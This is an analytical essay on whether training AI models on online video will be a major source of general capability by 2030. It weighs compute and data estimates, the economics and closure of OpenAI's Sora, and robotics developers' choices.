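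The developer could instead use its compute for a larger model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would train a model with about 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens. Even with no other training data, that would be enough for one pass over all online video only if each second were encoded in about 80 tokens or fewer. The effective stock of text would fall over 500 trillion tokens short of the total, but two or three passes over the filtered footage at 100 tokens a second would make up the difference.

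Those tokens might not substitute for text. If raw video helps text prediction as little at this scale as it did in Tong and colleagues' experiments, a developer could fill the gap in the token count with video and still have a model that wrote and reasoned as if it had trained only on the text.

If text ran short, the developer could train a larger model on the same text instead of turning to video, accepting fewer tokens per parameter and somewhat lower efficiency. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the effective stock of text is enough for a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and that enlarging the model beyond this point could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before they level off. Epoch AI's projected run for 2030, at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, is only 4 times larger than that. The margin is smaller for mixture-of-experts models, which Epoch AI thinks could use up the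 text with as little as a tenth of the compute. The 2030 run would then use 40 times the compute at which text became scarce, and the developer would have much more reason to look for other data.

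## Whether developers will spend their compute on video

By 2030, a leading developer could probably afford to train on most of the video online, provided the model only has to read it. But the same chips could also train on text, serve customers or run reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards it for succeeding. The case that video will still become a major driver of general capability by then has four premises:

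1. Text will stop being enough.
2. Developers will have enough compute to train on video at scale.
3. Compute spent on video will buy more capability than the same compute spent on synthetic text (text that AI models write), reinforcement learning or longer reasoning.
4. Developers will act on this in time to affect the models of 2030.

The third premise matters most because, if it is true, developers should want video even while they have plenty of text. Otherwise, a shortage of text will just push them towards the other options.

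### Running out of text

Text could stop being enough because there is too little of it, or because it lacks something that models need.

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which summarizes Epoch's study for Google DeepMind, estimates that there is enough public human-written text for scaling to continue until at least 2027. Video would last much longer. Peebles, who was running the Sora team at the time, told Sequoia Capital that he found it hard to imagine ever running out of video.

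Developers can make more text instead of turning to video. Epoch AI notes that models can generate text in large quantities, and that the success of reasoning models has made it clearer that this text is useful. Epoch AI can't rule out a data shortage but thinks developers could overcome one.

Synthetic text works best, though, where a program can check the result. Software and mathematics are Epoch AI's main examples of fields where a model can practise realistic tasks entirely on a computer. A program can run code to see whether it passes its tests, but it can't as easily check whether written instructions for folding a fitted sheet would work.

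LeCun holds the other version of the premise, that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, no matter how much text there is. In late 2025 he left Meta to found AMI Labs, which develops world models. These models predict how a situation will change and how an action will affect it.

Simulation is another source of physical knowledge besides video. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes how OpenAI trained a robot hand called Dactyl in simulation in 2018 and then transferred the skill to a real hand. The hand first learned to turn a block and, a year later, to manipulate a Rubik's cube. To prepare it for reality, the team kept changing the simulated friction, weights and other conditions. The real hand could then keep working even when researchers put a glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or prodded it.

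OpenAI nevertheless wound down its robotics work in 2020. Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later gave the shortage of robot data as one reason (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). A simulator can supply unlimited practice with a rigid cube, but wet cloth, tangled cables and half-open drawers are much harder to simulate, and online video contains plenty of them. The first premise is therefore fairly convincing for physical skills. For written work, the alternatives to human text look good enough that developers may not need video.

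### Competition for chips

The supply of compute is growing. Epoch AI projects that the computer clusters behind leading training runs will cost over $100 billion by 2030. Its more recent tracking finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. In the same quarter, the chip company Broadcom shipped enough of Google's TPU chips to match 2 million H100s, which is more than the estimated capacity of Colossus 2.

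Even as developers get more chips, they won't necessarily have any to spare for video. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens from AI models appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A company with customers waiting for coding agents loses revenue whenever it uses chips for a video experiment instead, and a large training run can occupy those chips for months.

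However, developers are getting more out of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. It also measured how long four leading models take to start answering as their input gets longer. The delay grew with the square of the length for two GPT-5.6 models but almost in proportion to the length for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. If the Claude models achieve this by using less compute for attention, the same methods could remove much of the extra compute needed to train on long clips. Response time is only indirect evidence of how much compute a model uses, since it also depends on how a company divides the work among its chips.

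A developer could test whether video helps without devoting half of a run to it. With 1% of a 10²⁸ FLOP run, it could train a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 460 million hours of footage at 100 tokens a second, not counting the compute for attention. That is about a sixth of all the video online. At Movie Gen's token rate, the same compute would cover only about 10 million hours. So the second premise looks safe for models that only take video as input, but much less safe for models that generate it, especially if the developer then has to serve millions of users.

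### Video against the alternatives

Peebles said in an interview with Sequoia Capital that video has much lower "intelligence per bit" than text, but that there is so much more video that the total is higher. He expected developers to keep adding video and keep seeing gains for a very long time.

For a developer with a fixed budget, the capability gained per unit of compute matters more than the total. Suppose that training on text yields 10 units of capability per unit of compute and training on video yields 1. Having a hundred times as much video makes no difference until the developer has used up the text, or has trained on it for so long that its yield falls below 1. Even then, video must also yield more than reinforcement learning and synthetic text. Peebles's argument therefore works only if the first two premises hold and these alternatives yield less than video.

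The experiments so far are not encouraging for video. Models trained with added video predicted text about as well as before, and adding more text instead would probably have helped more. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of video pretraining and reinforcement learning at equal compute, which is what the third premise is about. Reinforcement learning has an advantage because developers can directly reward the abilities they want, such as programming or legal analysis, while training on video rewards predicting video and would improve those abilities only as a side effect.

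Peebles would probably reply that small experiments don't show what happens at scale. He said that the first Sora began to track hidden objects only once its training compute passed a certain level, and that later models followed the laws of physics better. When a basketball player in a Sora 2 clip misses a shot, the ball usually rebounds from the backboard, whereas earlier models might have moved it into the hoop to match the prompt. He compared Sora 2 to GPT-3.5 and thought scientists would need one more big improvement before they could run experiments inside such a model.

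These are real gains in predicting video, but it is unclear whether the model would get better at anything else. A simulator accurate enough to replace some laboratory experiments would certainly count as general capability, and becoming one is probably the best way for a pure video model to meet the definition of a major driver. A model that can generate a convincing basketball shot is still a long way from this, because biological experiments depend on molecules that no ordinary camera records.

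A better defence of the third premise is that video and reinforcement learning may work well together. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces, so a model that has not learned how cloth moves may never fold a shirt by chance and earn the reward. Pretraining on video might help it succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to start working. This is plausible for robots, and perhaps for agents that operate software by looking at a screen. It is less plausible for mathematics, where pretraining on text already gives models enough to start from.

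### Which developers are betting on video

Google is best placed to act on the fourth premise because it owns YouTube, which holds most of the video online. It already includes video in Gemini's pretraining data and sells video generators. Google DeepMind has also released Gemini Robotics 2, which, according to 宋, extends its robot models to whole-body control. Google may be doing this because it expects video to drive general capability, or because it wants to sell video and robotics products.

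Even Google may not be free to use all this footage. Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter in December 2025 accusing it of infringing Disney's copyrights on a massive scale, according to *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Jin and Toonkel, 2026). For other developers, access to footage could be a bigger obstacle than compute.

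NVIDIA develops the Cosmos family of video models for robotics. It also sells the chips that video training needs in large numbers, so its investment in video is weaker evidence that other developers will follow than a similar investment by a company that has to buy the chips. A developer who shared LeCun's objection to predicting pixels might use a lot of compute to train on video without ever releasing a video generator.

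OpenAI's position has changed the most. The company wrote in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that systems able to simulate the world would be "critical" for training models that understand it deeply, but it closed Sora six months later.

Anthropic is the main example of a leading developer that sells no video generator. Jin and Toonkel describe OpenAI as lagging behind it in the market for AI tools that write software and do office work. A company can therefore build a very capable general model without running a video product, though the model may still have learned something from video.

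Training on video uses the same chips as training on text, so a developer that saw convincing results in 2028 could still change its plans for a 2030 run without building a different kind of data centre. But it would need footage, which takes time to filter and describe. Companies that already train on some video would find the switch much easier than those starting from nothing.

### The cost of Sora

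OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024 and released it to the public that December. In September 2025 it launched Sora 2 along with an app for making and sharing short clips. The team designed the app to get people to make videos as well as watch them, and it told Sequoia Capital that nearly every user made one on their first day and 70% did when they returned. Such high participation would be good for most social networks, but every new Sora clip used expensive chip time.

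In November 2025, Forbes estimated that OpenAI could be spending as much as $15 million a day on Sora videos. Dataconomy's *OpenAI reportedly burning $15M a day to power Sora video app* (2025) explains the calculation. People had downloaded the app 4.5 million times by the end of October. If a quarter of those users each made 10 videos a day, they would make about 11.3 million clips a day. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, estimated that a ten-second clip costs $1.30, which brings the total to about $14.6 million a day.

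The cost per clip is believable. According to Windows Central, Mathivanan assumed 40 minutes of GPU time at just under $2 an hour. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 9.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 40 minutes, close to the earlier estimate of 1.05 × 10¹⁸ for a 16-second Movie Gen clip with 50 guided steps. OpenAI was charging outside developers $1 for a ten-second Sora 2 clip at the time, so it may have been selling these clips slightly below cost.

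The number of clips is much more doubtful. At 40 GPU-minutes each, Forbes's figure of 11.3 million clips a day would keep about 310,000 GPUs running constantly. Jin and Toonkel report, based on data from the analytics company Similarweb, that the number of users peaked at roughly a million soon after launch and later fell below 500,000. Users at the peak would have had to make an average of about 11 videos a day each to reach Forbes's figure. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* also cautions that the estimate depends on changing quantities, including chip prices and efficiency.

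In the same investigation, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter. At $1.30 a clip, $1 million would pay for about 770,000 clips a day, or one and a half for each of 500,000 users. The true cost must have been higher, because a loss is net of revenue, but this figure is much easier to reconcile with the number of users.

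A third figure, $130 a clip, also circulates, and it is almost certainly $1.30 with the decimal point in the wrong place:

| Estimate | Clips a day | Cost per clip | Total a day | GPUs running constantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbes | 11.3 million | $1.30 | $15 million | about 310,000 |
| Loss reported by Jin and Toonkel, converted into clips | 770,000 | $1.30 | $1 million | about 21,000 |
| Decimal error | 11.3 million | $130 | $1.5 billion | about 30 million |

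At $2 an hour, a cost of $130 for ten seconds of video would equal 65 hours of GPU time. With the number of clips Forbes assumed, Sora would have needed about twenty times the capacity of Colossus 2. In just over a week, it would have cost as much as OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter of 2026, which Shao gives as a reported $10.9 billion.

Whatever the exact cost, the people running Sora knew it was a problem. Peebles wrote in October 2025 that the economics were "completely unsustainable".

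### Why OpenAI closed it

On 24 March 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company would close its video products. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment* (2026), relaying the first Wall Street Journal report, says the closure covered the Sora app and any plans for video in ChatGPT. The app shut down on 26 April. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 24 September as the closing date for the service for outside developers.

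The decision ended a partnership with Disney that OpenAI had announced three months earlier. Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion and let users put more than 200 of its characters in their videos. According to City AM's *OpenAI shuts Sora and drops Disney deal in AI reset*, the companies never completed the deal and no money changed hands.

Jin and Toonkel give the most detailed explanation. OpenAI was weeks from finishing a new model, code-named Spud, and wanted more chips for the coding and business products that would use it. Meanwhile, the Sora team was about to start training another video model, this one for use inside ChatGPT. OpenAI worked out what the training would cost and cancelled it. The company first planned to keep selling video generation through ChatGPT, but later decided to drop Sora completely.

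The chips Sora used probably mattered more to the decision than its daily loss, because OpenAI could use them for something it could sell at a profit. At $1 million a day, Sora would have lost about $91 million in a quarter, less than 1% of the operating loss that OpenAI reportedly made in the third quarter of 2026. If the whole loss went on renting H100s, Sora was using about 21,000 of them. In a month at 40% utilisation, they could perform about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within the range Factorial Funds estimated for training the original Sora.

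Demand and quality had also weakened. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora 2 Pro, the more advanced version, ranked only 19th on a leaderboard of video generators, well behind models from Google, xAI and two Chinese companies. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its executives wanted fewer side projects.

In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was considering reviving Sora through an outside company. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026), drawing on the same reporting, describes the company as a start-up that makes AI video tools for filmmakers. Its founders are Peebles, the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sujay Jaswa, a former chief financial officer of Dropbox. The start-up would get enough access to customise Sora substantially, though perhaps not the model's weights.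 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026) adds that OpenAI would receive a stake in the start-up. Neither company had commented publicly when the report came out.

A month earlier, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* had reported that the start-up planned to train its own video models. Starting from Sora would presumably cost less than that. Either way, the founders are aiming at filmmakers, so they are treating video generation as a specialised product.

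### What the closure implies about pretraining

OpenAI's decision is good evidence that it thought another video generator was a worse use of compute than its coding and business products. The company had two years of experience with Sora and could measure things that outsiders can't. Cancelling the next run would have been strange if its researchers had found that video training was making their general models much smarter.

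Jin and Toonkel report that some OpenAI researchers were surprised by how much compute the Sora team received, given that video tools made little money and did not improve the company's language models. This is at most indirect evidence against transfer, because the Sora team worked separately from the language-model researchers and kept much of its work secret from them. A video generator can't improve a language model unless someone trains the two together or uses one to make data for the other. Jin and Toonkel don't say whether OpenAI tried either.

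The closure is also weak evidence about models that take video as input. OpenAI could have stopped generating clips while putting more footage into GPT's pretraining, and no outsider would know. Copyright complaints, weak demand and the planned share sale would all have been reasons to close the app even if video were excellent training data. The Information reports that Google and xAI continued with video generation, so the companies evidently disagree about its value or have different uses for it.

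OpenAI's robotics plans are more informative. Artvoice's *Sora Is Being Shut Down By OpenAI* (2026) reports that when the company closed Sora, it told CBS News that the research team would continue to work on world simulation to advance robotics. OpenAI was still committing research to video, but for a narrower purpose.

By November 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its separate robotics team. A spokesperson told Shao that the company's researchers had assumed at the start of the year that robotics would build on models such as Sora. They had since found they could apply general-purpose models directly, including GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model. OpenAI therefore moved the robotics researchers into its main research group. 宋 adds that the work no longer involved distilling an internal video model.

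An NVIDIA test gives some outside support for this. According to UA.News' *OpenAI disbands standalone robotics team*, NVIDIA tested an agent based on Astra on simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. The agent succeeded 74.8% of the time, compared with 51% for the best specialised robot models. It used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but 宋 reports that Astra still succeeded 66.3% of the time without it.

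That result came from a simulation, where a slow model can take any amount of time between movements. UA.News reports researchers' concern that large language models are slow and need a constant connection to a data centre, so robots may still need small specialised models on board. OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs, which gave it a reason to present the reorganisation as a technical discovery.

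Astra would also be weaker evidence against video if its pretraining included a lot of footage, since some of its skill with robots could have come from that footage. Unless OpenAI publishes a comparison of models trained with and without video, Astra's success shows only that a robot may not need a separate video model.

### Three outcomes for 2030

Nobody seems to have published a probability that video will become a major driver by 2030. Existing forecasts cover compute, data or particular abilities, so they are only indirect evidence about video's role.

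On present evidence, video will most likely be **a specialised expense**. This outcome requires only that reinforcement learning and synthetic text keep working and that video continues to add little to performance on written tasks. Spending on video could still grow a great deal. Google, xAI and the new film start-up may all train larger video generators, and companies will want models that can answer questions about footage.

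The 2030 forecasts in Epoch AI's study are compatible with this outcome. Epoch AI expects models to write complex scientific software, help mathematicians formalise proofs and answer difficult questions about laboratory procedures. It extrapolates these abilities from benchmarks of code, mathematics and text, without assuming a breakthrough from video. The forecasts were made in 2025 and may prove too cautious, but faster progress by the same methods would make video less necessary.

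Video pretraining could end up driving progress only in robotics. For that to happen, it would have to make robots clearly better in unfamiliar places but do little to improve models' written work. It would also have to beat simulation, data from the robots themselves, and general models like Astra. V-JEPA 2's success with less than 62 hours of robot footage is encouraging, and a compact video-trained model might be able to run on a robot that couldn't run Astra.

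Some companies are spending as if specialised training will matter. 宋 reports that Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, plans to use up to 100,000 GPUs to train its models. If these were H100s, they could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation, which is two-thirds of the estimated training compute of Grok 4. How much of that will go to video is unknown. Robots in use could also eventually record so much data that internet footage becomes less important.

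OpenAI's change of mind makes this outcome less likely than it looked in March 2026, at least in the form of a separate video model. The company still wants to build robots, and Altman hopes to show its own humanoid in public in 2027. If such robots work well with a general model trained mostly on text, developers will have little reason to spend compute on video as well. Video will look more attractive again if the robots follow instructions correctly but keep dropping things.

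To be a major driver, video would have to clearly improve tasks that involve no camera. The gain might appear only at a scale far beyond the published experiments, as Peebles's account of Sora suggests. It might also come from footage that those experiments left out, such as narrated repairs or screen recordings of people working, because these show steps that people skip when they write instructions.

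Spending even 1% of a training run's compute on video might be enough to produce a gain, but developers would have to notice it. A company that adds video to every model, and never trains a comparison model without it, may never learn what the video contributed.

Suppose someone gives each of the first two premises a 90% chance, the third a 20% chance if the first two hold, and the fourth a 60% chance if the first three hold. The chance that all four hold is then about 10%. These figures are only illustrative, and the result depends mainly on the probability of the third premise. Raising that to 50% would bring the total to about 24%.

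A comparison of narrated video with text, which the small studies did not make, could justify such a change. If each of the two models used perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, pretraining both would cost about $2.8 million at $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, which is less than three days of Sora's reported losses. The developer would then give both models the same reinforcement learning and test them on written work. If the model trained with video did clearly better and the results were published by about 2028, other developers would still have time to use them in their 2030 models.
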